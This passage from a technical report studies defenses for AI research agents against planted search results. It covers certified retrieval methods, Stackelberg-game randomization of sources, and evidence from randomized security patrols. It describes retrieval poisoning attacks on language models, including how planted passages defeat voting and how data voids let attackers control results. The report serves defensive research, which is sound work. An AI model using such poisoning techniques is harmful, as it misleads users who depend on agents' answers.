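This limit makes it possible to calculate the worst an attacker could do. The calculation is easiest for a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote. Let *k* be the number of retrieved passages and *k′* the number an attacker can plant. The planted passages push out the lowest-ranked clean ones, which leaves *k* − *k′* clean votes. The result is safe if

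votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > *k′*

If an attacker plants one of ten passages, nine clean votes remain. If those votes split five to three with one "don't know", the attacker's vote can raise the runner-up only to four, so the leading answer still wins. If they split five to four, the attacker can force a tie and the guarantee fails.

For free text, the method sorts the keywords from the clean passages into those that always pass the threshold, those that never can, and those the attacker can make pass or fail. It then generates an answer for every combination of keywords the attacker could produce and records the worst answer.

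This calculation produces a robustness certificate, which guarantees a minimum answer quality for one question, with a particular model and set of clean passages, as long as the attacker controls at most *k′* of the retrieved passages. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the entire defense, writes anything in the planted passages and places them anywhere in the list. Because the calculation requires the correct answer and passages known to be clean, it measures how well a system does on a test set and cannot guarantee the quality of a live answer.

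On questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary system. RobustRAG had certified correct answers for 38 percent of the questions, while the ordinary system had none. The tests used models from 2023 or earlier and focused on one planted passage in ten.

That limit on planted passages is the main weakness. Xiang and colleagues note that a correct answer is possible only if useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones, and they expect a trusted search engine to keep malicious pages rare. SearchGEO's attackers controlled three of ten results, and in a data void an attacker may control every relevant result. The certificate also covers only one retrieval. If an agent searches again using a term from a planted page, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, most of the next results may come from the attacker.

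Voting can fail even with one planted document if the other passages lack the answer or disagree. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested a simple version with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and one planted document per question. The attack's success rate fell from 57.5 to 38.2 percent with five passages and to 31.4 percent with ten, but answers took five and ten times as long. Voting also suits questions that one document can answer. An agent that must combine a price from one page with a specification from another gains little from reading the pages separately.

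### Cheaper methods and weaker guarantees

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. It turns each combination into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the combination at the center of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. The model then answers once, from an average of that combination's passages, instead of generating an answer from every passage.

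The method's guarantee holds only if more than half of the three-passage combinations contain no planted passage. If one of eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 combinations meet that condition. If two are planted, only 20 do, and the guarantee fails. The published tests planted only one passage.

PRA-RAG's certificate also guarantees less than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which an attacker can shift the averaged embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. In the main tests with Mistral-7B, the certified limit under attack was 69 to 89 degrees, and two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure. The proof that the method selects clean passages also assumes that combinations containing planted text lie apart from clean ones. A planted page that closely imitates real pages might violate this assumption.

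PRA-RAG performed better in tests than its certificate guarantees. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it reduced one attack's success rate with Mistral-7B from 46 to 1 percent, while RobustRAG reduced it to 9 percent. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. However, RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack, with 66 percent correct on Natural Questions compared with 62 percent for PRA-RAG, and 56 percent compared with 37 percent on questions that combine facts from several documents.

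*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) intervenes earlier, when the system chooses which documents to retrieve. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages the embeddings within different combinations of them. It then selects documents by vote, keeping those that rank highly for the most combinations. This reduces the influence of a few words inserted to attract a particular query. With five fragments in combinations of three, two poisoned fragments appear together in only three of the ten combinations. The paper shows that the attacker then loses the vote, provided that one poisoned fragment alone cannot corrupt a combination.

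RAGPart cannot stop a document that gives a direct but false answer to the question, such as a page stating that Berlin is the capital of France. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no retrieval method can, because the page is relevant to the question. Much of the pre-positioned evidence discussed in this report takes this form.

### Choosing a defense for each task

An operator can choose by asking four questions in order.

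1. Can a source that outsiders cannot edit settle the matter? Certifications, company filings, drug labels, internal records and software from a vetted registry usually qualify. The agent should consult that source every time, check its authenticity, and search for the exact name before fetching a resource. Randomization adds little here and may send the agent to a worse source.
2. If not, do many organizations report the answer from separate origins? For election results and other short facts, the agent can count origins and answer from each document separately. The operator should set *k′* to the number of sources an attacker could plausibly plant, and have the agent report that the evidence is inconclusive when the vote is closer than that.
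3. Is there almost nothing on the subject? The agent should tell the user so, or refer the question to a person. Random searches would probably lead back to the same few pages.
4. Does the answer depend on what members of the public have written? Restaurant tips, long-term product experience and fixes for new software faults often exist nowhere else. The operator can choose a resistant model and warn it about planted evidence, but some attacks will still succeed. Randomization may help if there are many sources of similar quality and the attacker can afford to plant material in only a few.

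Many tasks need more than one of these defenses. For the water filter, the agent can always check certification in the certifier's database, then read a random selection of forum threads about leaks and taste. The threads can then influence only its choice among certified filters.

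## Calculating how much to randomize with a Stackelberg game

An operator who randomizes among sources has to decide how often the agent should read each one. If the agent favors the best source, the attacker knows where to plant evidence, but if it reads them all equally often, it loses some of the best source's value. The operator can use a Stackelberg game to calculate the right balance.

### What the attacker knows

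In a Stackelberg game, the leader chooses first, and the follower sees that choice and responds. Here the operator leads and the attacker follows. The leader commits to its choice and cannot change it after the follower has responded. A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice.

The operator commits to probabilities, such as reading source A in 44 percent of runs, rather than to a particular source. The attacker may well learn these probabilities. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual reason, which is that a defender has to act every day, while an attacker can watch for a long time before acting once. If the research agent is public, the attacker can count the sources it cites over repeated runs. But the attacker can't tell from this count which source the agent will draw next, and has to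 plant the evidence before that draw.

The defense depends on the attacker having to act before seeing the draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which models defenders who can monitor only part of a network, points out that if the attacker saw each draw first, no random mix could do better than the best fixed choice.

Let *p_i* be the probability that the agent reads source *i*. Let value(*i*, *j*) be what the run is worth to the operator if the agent reads source *i* after the attacker has corrupted source *j*, and let gain(*i*, *j*) be what it is worth to the attacker. The operator's problem is then:

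choose the *p_i* to maximize Σ *p_i* × value(*i*, *j\**)

where *j\** is the source *j* that maximizes Σ *p_i* × gain(*i*, *j*)

The operator works out which source the attacker would corrupt under each possible set of probabilities, then picks the set that leaves the agent best off after that attack.

### Two sources and a saboteur

Suppose an agent reads one of two sources. It gains 10 points from source A or 6 from source B if the source it reads is clean, and loses 10 points if that source is corrupted. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible can corrupt one source beforehand.

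| | A corrupted | B corrupted | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads A | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent reads B | 6 | −10 | 6 |

If the agent reads A with probability *p*, its average result is:

- −10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 16*p* if the attacker corrupts A
- 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 if the attacker corrupts B

The saboteur picks the attack that gives the agent the lower average result. As *p* rises, the first result falls and the second rises, so the agent's worst-case result is highest when the two are equal. Setting 6 − 16*p* = 20*p* − 10 gives *p* = 16/36 = 4/9. The agent should therefore read A in about 44 percent of runs and B in about 56 percent. Its average under attack is then 6 − 16 × 4/9 = −1.11, compared with −10 if it always reads A.

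The agent reads A, the better source, less often because a corrupted A does more damage. Corrupting A turns 10 points into −10, a loss of 20, while corrupting B causes a loss of 16. When the agent reads A with probability 4/9, the expected losses are equal (4/9 × 20 = 5/9 × 16), so the saboteur does equally well by attacking either source.

Without an attacker, the same mix averages 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 6 = 7.78 points, and always reading A would give 10. Randomizing therefore costs 2.22 points when there is no attack and saves 8.89 when there is one. If *q* is the chance that an attacker has corrupted one of the two sources, randomizing pays when

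8.89*q* > 2.22(1 − *q*), or *q* > 20%

The agent should always read A when *q* is below 20 percent and use the 4/9 mix when it is above. No mix in between does better at any value of *q*. The threshold is the difference in quality between the sources divided by the loss from a corrupted A, which here is (10 − 6) / 20. Most everyday questions probably have much less than a 20 percent chance of being attacked. With these payoffs, randomization makes sense only for topics that attract attackers, such as products with aggressive sellers.

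### More sources and more lookups

The same reasoning works for any number of sources if the attacker is a saboteur who can corrupt one of them. The operator ranks the sources by their value when clean and starts with the best. The operator then adds the next source if its clean value is higher than the average result of the current mix, allowing for the chance of attack. Within the mix, the probability of choosing each source is inversely proportional to the loss from its corruption.

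Suppose a third source, C, is worth 2 points when clean. The agent should use it only if the chance of attack exceeds 65 percent. If an attack is certain, the agent should read A in 26 percent of runs, B in 32 percent and C in 43 percent, for an average of 0.21 points. It reads C, the worst source, most often because it loses the fewest points when C is corrupted. Without an attack, the same mix averages only 5.32 points. Alternatives of equal quality help much more. With ten sources like B, each read a tenth of the time, the agent averages 6 points without an attack and 4.4 with one.

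Reading several sources per run can raise or lower the attacker's chance of success, depending on how the agent combines them. Suppose the agent draws three of ten equally good sources and the attacker has corrupted one. If one corrupted source is enough to spoil the answer, reading three sources instead of one raises the risk from 10 to 30 percent. If the agent goes by the majority and the clean sources agree, one corrupted source does no harm. An attacker who corrupts two of the ten then succeeds only when the agent draws both, which is one run in 15 (3/10 × 2/9), compared with one in five for an agent that reads a single source. In the equations, the probabilities now add up to the number of lookups instead of 1. A later section explains how to draw sets of sources that match these probabilities.

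### Attackers who pay for each source

Someone who attacks for profit will leave a source alone if corrupting it costs more than it earns. In the first section's hypothetical attack, corrupting a source that the agent always reads would earn the attacker $3,000 (10,000 runs × 30 percent of answers changed × $1), and corrupting one that the agent reads with probability *p* would earn $3,000 × *p*.

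Suppose source A costs $2,000 to corrupt and source B costs $1,500. Attacking A loses money if the agent reads it in less than two-thirds of runs, and attacking B loses money if the agent reads it in less than half. Setting *p* just below two-thirds makes both attacks unprofitable, so no profit-seeking attacker corrupts either source. The agent then averages almost 8.67 points, more than the 7.78 it gets from the 4/9 mix when nobody attacks.

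If corrupting a source costs only $200, as in the original example, the agent must read each source in at most one run in 15 to deter attacks, which requires at least 15 usable sources. Adding a comment to a forum thread may cost far less than $200, so randomization alone will rarely deter such an attack. The agent can read a source more often if it is expensive to corrupt.

### Attackers with other aims

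The saboteur's game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses. This is seldom true with real attackers. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) cites research on terrorism showing that attackers also care about costs and publicity, which may matter little to the defender.

Suppose the attacker is a seller promoting a bad product. The seller earns 1 point when the agent reads a corrupted A and 2 points when it reads a corrupted B, perhaps because B links directly to shops. The agent's payoffs stay the same. Corrupting A earns the seller *p* on average and corrupting B earns 2(1 − *p*), so the seller prefers B when *p* is below two-thirds. The operator can therefore have the agent read A as often as possible while keeping B the more attractive target. With *p* just below two-thirds, the seller corrupts B and the agent averages almost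 20 × 2/3 − 10 = 3.33 points.

An operator may face both kinds of attacker. If sellers make up less than 44 percent of attackers, the best probability of reading A is still 4/9, but above that share it jumps to about two-thirds. An operator who knows nothing about the attacker's aims can use 4/9, which guarantees an average payoff of at least −1.11 against anyone who corrupts one of the two sources. If the attacker is known to be a seller, using 4/9 yields an average payoff more than four points below the best available.

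### Solving larger games

With more sources, a computer can find the probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns when the limits on them are also weighted sums. For a saboteur, the program is:

maximize *v*, subject to Σ *p_i* × value(*i*, *j*) ≥ *v* for every source *j*, with no *p_i* negative and all of them adding up to 1

Here *v* is a result that the agent can count on no matter which source the attacker corrupts. In the two-source game, the limits are *v* ≤ 6 − 16*p* and *v* ≤ 20*p* − 10, and the highest *v* that satisfies both is −1.11.

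When the attacker has other aims, one program is not enough, because the attacker's choice changes with the probabilities. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, describes a solution that takes each possible response in turn. For every source, the computer finds the best probabilities under which the attacker would choose to corrupt that source. It then keeps the best of these results. For the seller, this takes two programs:

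- To make the seller corrupt A, *p* must be at least 2/3. The best result is 6 − 16 × 2/3 = −4.67.
- To make the seller corrupt B, *p* must be at most 2/3. The best result is 20 × 2/3 − 10 = 3.33.

The second is better, so the operator chooses *p* = 2/3.

Linear programming can solve larger games, where trying every combination of probabilities would be impractical. For a game with ten sources, ten small linear programs find the exact answer. Searching the same game in steps of 1 percent would mean checking more than four trillion combinations, and the exact answer might lie between the steps.

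The problem is harder with several types of attacker, because the computer has to check every combination of their responses. Ten sources and three types of attacker give 1,000 combinations. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of types grows. An operator with a few sources and two or three types of attacker can still solve it.

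### What commitment gains

Conitzer explains that letting an attacker learn the probabilities is not dangerous if the leader chooses them well. In a zero-sum game, announcing the best mix neither helps nor hurts the leader. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who announces "rock" will lose, but announcing an equal chance of all three moves gives the opponent no advantage.

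In other games the announcement can help. Conitzer's example has the following payoffs, with the leader's listed first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader should play up, because it pays more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to down, the follower does better by playing right, and the leader gets 2. Right is still the follower's better choice if the leader commits to playing down 51 percent of the time and up the rest, and the leader then averages 2.49. The leader has to keep the drawn move hidden, because if the follower saw it before choosing, the leader could never get more than 2.

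The seller game works in the same way. If the seller could not observe how often the agent reads each source, both sides would have to anticipate each other. The result would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The agent would still read A two-thirds of the time, but the seller would corrupt A with probability 5/9 and the agent would average −1.11. When the seller knows the agent's probabilities, the agent can average almost 3.33, so the operator benefits from the seller knowing them.

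That benefit disappears if the attacker doubts the commitment. Once the seller has corrupted B, the agent would do best to read A every time, and a seller who expects that will corrupt A instead. Conitzer's paper on partial commitment shows that a defender cannot build a reputation for choices that outsiders cannot tell apart. In one of its examples, the defender gets 6.5 when outsiders can see every choice, 3.5 when some choices look alike to them, and 2 when all do. An agent's citations reveal only part of what it reads, so its operator probably has only partial commitment. This does not matter against a saboteur, because the 4/9 mix guarantees the same result whether or not the saboteur believes the commitment.

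### When it does not matter whether the attacker is watching

An operator often cannot tell whether an attacker has studied the agent. Korzhyk and colleagues found conditions under which this uncertainty does not affect the choice of probabilities. They studied security games, in which a defender covers some targets and an attacker picks one. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender has covered it. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

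The main condition is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. If this holds and the attacker picks a single target, every optimal Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can then use the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching.

The two-source game meets these conditions if a source counts as covered when the agent does not read it. This is why the agent reads A two-thirds of the time in both versions of the seller game. With three sources of unequal quality, the game no longer fits the conditions exactly, because the result also depends on which clean source the agent reads.

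The equivalence can also fail when an attacker hits several targets at once. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With one attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, even when guards could not cover only part of a set of targets. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often. This exception matters for agents because someone can post the same false claim on many websites.

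### Why the exact optimum is fragile

When *p* is exactly 2/3, the seller earns the same from corrupting either source. The calculation assumes the seller then picks B, which gives the agent 3.33 points. If the seller picks A, the agent gets −4.67.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this is the normal situation. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. In their main theorem, the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, and it is either pure (the leader always makes the same choice) or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimum is also stable with probability one.

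The seller game shows why. As long as the seller keeps corrupting B, the agent does better the more often it reads A. The operator therefore raises *p* until the seller is about to switch, so the best mix is exactly at the switching point. In nearly every game, one of the two responses at that point is worse for the leader than the other. Bulinski and colleagues also showed that this difference is seldom negligible. The chance that the best commitment is mixed and the difference is smaller than a given amount shrinks in proportion to that amount.

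Zero-sum games are an exception. At 4/9 the saboteur is also indifferent, but both responses leave the agent with −1.11, so the two-source result is stable. If an attacker's aims are nearly opposite to the operator's, the gap is small.

Operators still have reason to randomize despite the theorem. Bulinski and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that in nearly all games, the leader can get as close as it likes to the best value by moving slightly away from the switching point. They recommend choosing a mix that still works if the attacker's response is slightly worse than its best one. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) makes this precise by letting the follower choose any response within a set margin of the best one. If the seller might accept up to 0.2 points less than the maximum, the operator should lower *p* from 0.67 to 0.60. The agent then averages 2 points when the seller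 corrupts B.

A margin is also necessary because attackers estimate the probabilities from limited observations. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies followers who see only some of the leader's past draws. In one example, the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0 because the follower's estimate lands on the wrong side of the switching point half the time. More observations do not solve this problem if the leader stays exactly at that point. The leader can solve it by moving the commitment slightly away from the switching point, and this distance can shrink as the follower sees more draws.

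Suppose the seller watches 100 runs before choosing a source. If *p* is two-thirds, the seller has about a 50 percent chance of misjudging which source is more profitable, and the agent averages about −0.8 points. If *p* is 0.60, that chance falls to about 9 percent, and the agent averages about 1.5 points. Muthukumar and Sahai note that a follower's mistakes can only help the leader in a zero-sum game. The 4/9 mix therefore needs no margin.

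### How well the model fits evidence gathering

The payoffs are guesses. Nobody can say precisely what a misleading product review costs a user, or how much better one forum is than another. Changing one number at a time in the saboteur example shows which results depend on these guesses:

| Change to the example | Probability of reading A | Chance of attack above which randomizing pays |
|---|---|---|
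| None | 44% | 20% |
| A corrupted source costs 100 points | 49% | 4% |
| A corrupted source is worth 0 | 38% | 40% |
| Clean B is worth 9 | 49% | 5% |
| Clean B is worth 2 | 38% | 40% |

The best probability hardly changes, but the threshold varies by a factor of eleven. An operator with rough estimates can therefore find a reasonable mix, but cannot easily tell whether to randomize at all. That decision also requires guessing the chance of attack. Randomization is easiest to justify when the sources are almost equally good or a wrong answer would do serious harm.

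The assumption that the attacker corrupts only one source is harder to defend. With the three-source mix, the agent averages 0.21 points if one source is corrupted, −4.89 if two are and −10 if all three are. Two sources may also take their material from the same place, in which case one planted page corrupts both. The operator should count only sources that an attacker would have to corrupt separately.

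Seeing past draws does not help a saboteur if each draw is independent of the earlier ones, but a saboteur who sees the current draw can defeat the defense. If the agent draws a source on Monday and uses it all week, a saboteur who learns of the choice on Tuesday can corrupt that source, and the agent gets −10 for the rest of the week. A saboteur who can see the agent's network traffic and edit a page before the agent opens it has the same advantage. When an agent draws several sources together, seeing one of them may also reveal others, a problem that Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) call the *Curse of Correlation*.

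No published study appears to have applied a security game to an AI agent's search policy. The closest proposal is *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, a position paper by Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026). It recommends security games, which airports and the US Coast Guard have used to schedule patrols, for auditing training data, assigning reviewers to test models and choosing which model handles which task. It reports no experiments, and its list of open problems includes estimating the payoffs and dealing with partly visible audits. *MEMSAD* (2026) models attacks on an agent's stored memory as a Stackelberg game, but the defender commits to a rule for detecting malicious entries rather than a choice of what to read. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024) covers the search engine's side, where publishers adapt their pages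 to a ranking rule that can be interpreted as giving each publisher a probability of ranking first.

The nearest tested equivalent comes from engineering. *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (2015) considers a system that tracks a moving quantity with several sensors while an adversary feeds false data to some of them. The defender chooses among seven combinations of sensors, using a linear program to calculate the probability of choosing each. Simulated attacks increased the tracking error less with this mix than when the defender chose all seven equally often or always used the same one. However, engineers can calculate how much a false reading will distort an estimate. The operator of a research agent would first have to measure how much a planted page changes the agent's answers.

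## What randomized patrols and inspections have achieved in practice

Police, air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers have used security games to randomize their patrols since 2007. In practice, the method has produced schedules that staff can follow and outsiders find hard to predict, but there is much less evidence on whether those schedules prevent attacks.

| System | User | What it randomizes | Limits on the schedule |
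|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from August 2007 | Checkpoints on roads into the airport, and dog patrols among its eight terminals | Number of checkpoints and dog teams; officers can require or forbid a checkpoint |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, in a pilot from October 2009 | Which flights carry marshals | Marshals must return to their starting city and cannot take overlapping flights |
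| PROTECT | US Coast Guard in Boston, from April 2011 | Patrol routes, start times and the crew's activity in each area | Patrols start and end at base, move between neighboring areas and have a time limit |
| PAWS | Rangers in a Malaysian forest, from November 2014 | Daily foot patrols against poachers | About 10 km a day over passable ground, starting and ending at a base camp |

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) introduced the first of these systems, ARMOR. In each system, people estimate how much an attack on each target would matter, and the software calculates probabilities and uses them to draw a random schedule. PROTECT later spread to New York and then to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

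### Simulations and laboratory games

ARMOR replaced a schedule that was easy to learn. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the airport police had run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a rotation with some random changes, but in which no checkpoint ever appeared on two consecutive days. In its simulations, an attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. The defender did worse than with ARMOR when using a strict rotation, or a random schedule whose only rule was against using the same checkpoint two days in a row. An agent that never uses the same source twice in a row has the same weakness.

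Weighting also improved scores in the simulations. Three dog teams following ARMOR's probabilities scored 1.11 points on average across four games, while six teams that visited every terminal equally often scored −1.47. For IRIS, in a region with 2,571 flights a week, equal probabilities scored 19 percent lower than the calculated ones.

These comparisons favor the calculated schedules because the simulated attacker has the same payoffs that the software used to calculate them, so they show how large the advantage is if those payoffs are right. The IRIS payoffs were hypothetical, since the real ones are secret. Taylor and colleagues tested how much errors would matter by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. ARMOR's schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. Many Stackelberg solutions are also fragile because they assume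 that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will pick the one best for the defender. Taylor and colleagues tested this assumption in the dog-patrol games, and the police did about equally well whether the attacker picked the best target for them, the worst or a random one.

In a laboratory game, paid volunteers tried to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it on different schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal probabilities in every condition, whether the volunteers knew nothing about the defense or knew its exact probabilities. The game is better evidence than a simulation because people made the choices, though they were volunteers rather than terrorists.

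### Expert judgment and mock attackers

Senior airport police officers said ARMOR made the airport safer, and in a review, Israeli transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defenses. The Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally before starting the pilot program but disclosed no details, so the public evidence for IRIS comes almost entirely from simulations.

The Coast Guard also set up a team to assess Boston's port from the viewpoint of an attacker linked to al-Qaeda. The team judged that patrols deterred attacks better after the system's introduction than before (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). The paper gives no figures, and the team was partly judging its own work because it had also improved the crews' patrol instructions. A live exercise in which mock attackers try to get past working guards would be more realistic, but it is expensive and can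 endanger the participants.

### Field data

At Los Angeles airport, checkpoints detected 4 drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. But the police had also received a larger budget, ran several checkpoints a day instead of one, and moved them during the day. Any of these changes could have raised the count. People carrying drugs are also not the attackers that ARMOR was designed to stop.

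The Boston patrol records are more informative about predictability. Before PROTECT, the Coast Guard patrolled much less on one day of the week and much more on another, and it did not visit the most valuable areas consistently. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and crews patrolled the valuable areas steadily. Crews also reported illicit activity, which they had not done before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. The new patrol instructions may explain some of those reports.

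Users sometimes mistook randomness for a fault. One complained that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If the software picks one of 24 starting hours with equal probability each day, on average about two of the 24 will still be unused after 60 days. Reviewers of a randomized agent's logs will need to do the same kind of calculation before concluding that something is wrong.

The early PAWS patrols in Malaysia found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometer, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) say in *PAWS* that the comparison is unfair because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. They expected the benefit of randomization to appear only in the long term.

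Later field tests were better designed, but they tested predictions of poaching rather than random patrols. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) used PAWS to predict poaching in seldom-patrolled parts of two parks, and sent rangers there without telling them the predictions. In the first Cambodian trial, rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares. In a Ugandan trial, the corresponding figures were 17 of 36, 7 of 34 and 1 of 13. These results are good evidence that the software can predict where poachers go. They do not show whether random patrols are harder for poachers to predict, because nobody compared random patrols with fixed ones.

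Simple before-and-after counts can mislead here too. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an earlier one-month trial in Uganda in which rangers found three sets of snares, more than in 91 percent of past months. Xu and colleagues call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

### Why nobody has measured deterrence

To measure deterrence, researchers would have to know how many attacks would have happened without the patrols. The available counts are ambiguous. Rangers should eventually find fewer snares if patrols deter poachers, but more if patrols are sent to places with more snares. Arrests can likewise rise because checkpoints have improved or because crime has increased.

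Switching a system on and off would allow a fairer comparison, but Taylor and colleagues consider that impractical at best and unethical at worst. Jain and colleagues add that attackers respond to the security they have observed over time, so frequent switching would change the behavior under study. Even a real drop in attacks on one airport might mean that attackers had chosen another target. The airport would still count that as success, as would an operator protecting a single research agent.

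### Pollution on unmonitored days

Air pollution data provide clear evidence that people exploit predictable schedules. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measured airborne particles only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), by the economist Eric Zou, uses satellite data to compare those days with the five in between. Satellites can estimate particle levels from how the particles scatter and absorb light, even when ground monitors are off. Around the six-day monitors, these levels were about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

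Weekly patterns in traffic or industry cannot easily explain the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. Tampering with the monitors cannot explain it either, since the satellite readings do not depend on them. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared after six-day monitors closed. It was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

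The gap is small on average, but the average includes many places and polluters with little reason to respond. The study measured the harm from a predictable schedule but did not test a random one. Its method is useful for agents because the satellite provided a record independent of the inspection schedule. An operator can similarly fetch the pages an agent uses at other times and from other network addresses, then compare the copies. Differences may reveal a site that alters its content only for the agent's expected visits.

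### Attackers who see little or choose imperfectly

Attackers may know less about the schedule than the Stackelberg model assumes. Some will not carry out long surveillance, and undercover marshals are hard to observe. Korzhyk and colleagues found conditions under which defenders can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker is watching. The Los Angeles checkpoints meet these conditions, but air marshals may not, because they have to fly whole tours.

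Real attackers also make mistakes. Quantal response is a model in which they choose better options more often, but not always:

probability of choosing target *i* = e^(λ*u_i*) / Σ e^(λ*u_k*)

Here *u_i* is what the attacker expects to gain from target *i*, and the sum covers all targets. When λ is 0, the attacker picks at random. As λ rises, the attacker becomes more likely to pick the target with the highest expected gain.

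Quantal response changes the best schedule against the seller in the previous section, who gains *p* (the probability that the agent reads A) from corrupting source A and 2(1 − *p*) from corrupting source B. The agent's best responses are:

| Seller's behavior | Best probability of reading A | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random (λ = 0) | 100% | 0 |
| Usually picks the better target (λ = 10) | 60% | 1.33 |
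| Always picks the better target | Just under 67% | Almost 3.33 |

If the agent read A exactly two-thirds of the time, the seller with λ = 10 would corrupt A half the time, and the agent's payoff would be −0.67. If a seller picks which source to corrupt at random, the agent gains nothing from randomizing and should always read the better source.

PROTECT was the first deployed security system to use quantal response, in which a parameter λ sets how consistently an attacker chooses the best target. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose the best target. An and colleagues set λ to 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range. Because λ multiplies the payoffs, its meaning depends on their scale, so an operator cannot copy the value of 1.5 for an agent.

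In simulations, PROTECT's schedule did better over this range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew when crews failed to carry out the schedule exactly. A schedule for a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets equally weak, so a missed patrol at any of them lowers the defender's guaranteed result. PROTECT's schedule usually had only one weakest target. The simulated attackers all followed quantal response, so the test could not show whether real attackers do.

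*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes two other models, which make different predictions. In anchoring theory, people see probabilities as more equal than they are, so an attacker might think the agent reads a source 55 percent of the time when it actually reads it 60 percent of the time. In prospect theory, people misjudge probabilities and also care more about losses than about equal gains. Researchers have not agreed on which model fits people best. Żychowski and Mańdziuk avoided choosing one by training a neural network on past attacks, but they used 5,000 simulated examples per game. Most operators will have far fewer real examples, so they should prefer a mix that works reasonably well under several models.

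### What carries over to software agents

Estimating values by type is a practical method that transfers well to AI agents. In one test of IRIS, users entered 114 values for features of flights instead of 10,284 values for individual flights. An agent's operator can likewise estimate the value and risk of each type of source, such as forums, shops and testing laboratories, without scoring every page.

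A second precaution is to calculate probabilities only for choices the agent can carry out. An early version of PAWS, a system for planning wildlife patrols, gave Ugandan rangers a route that crossed a body of water, so they walked around it and no longer followed the plan. Similarly, an AI agent that randomly selects a database it cannot open and falls back on its usual forum will use that forum more often than intended.

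Other parts of the comparison fail. A guard protects a place by visiting it, whereas an agent that reads a page exposes itself to any material planted there. Guards are also scarce, so they must choose among targets. Lookups use few enough resources that an agent can often consult every approved source, and then the main problem is how to weigh what it finds.

A planted false page can also stay in place until the agent reads it, whereas a poacher has to return to a snare and an attacker at an airport has to act at a particular moment. If each run has a 5 percent chance of retrieving the page, the chance that at least one of 60 independent runs does so is 95 percent. Randomizing the time of a search helps only when the content is short-lived, such as an edit that moderators will soon remove.

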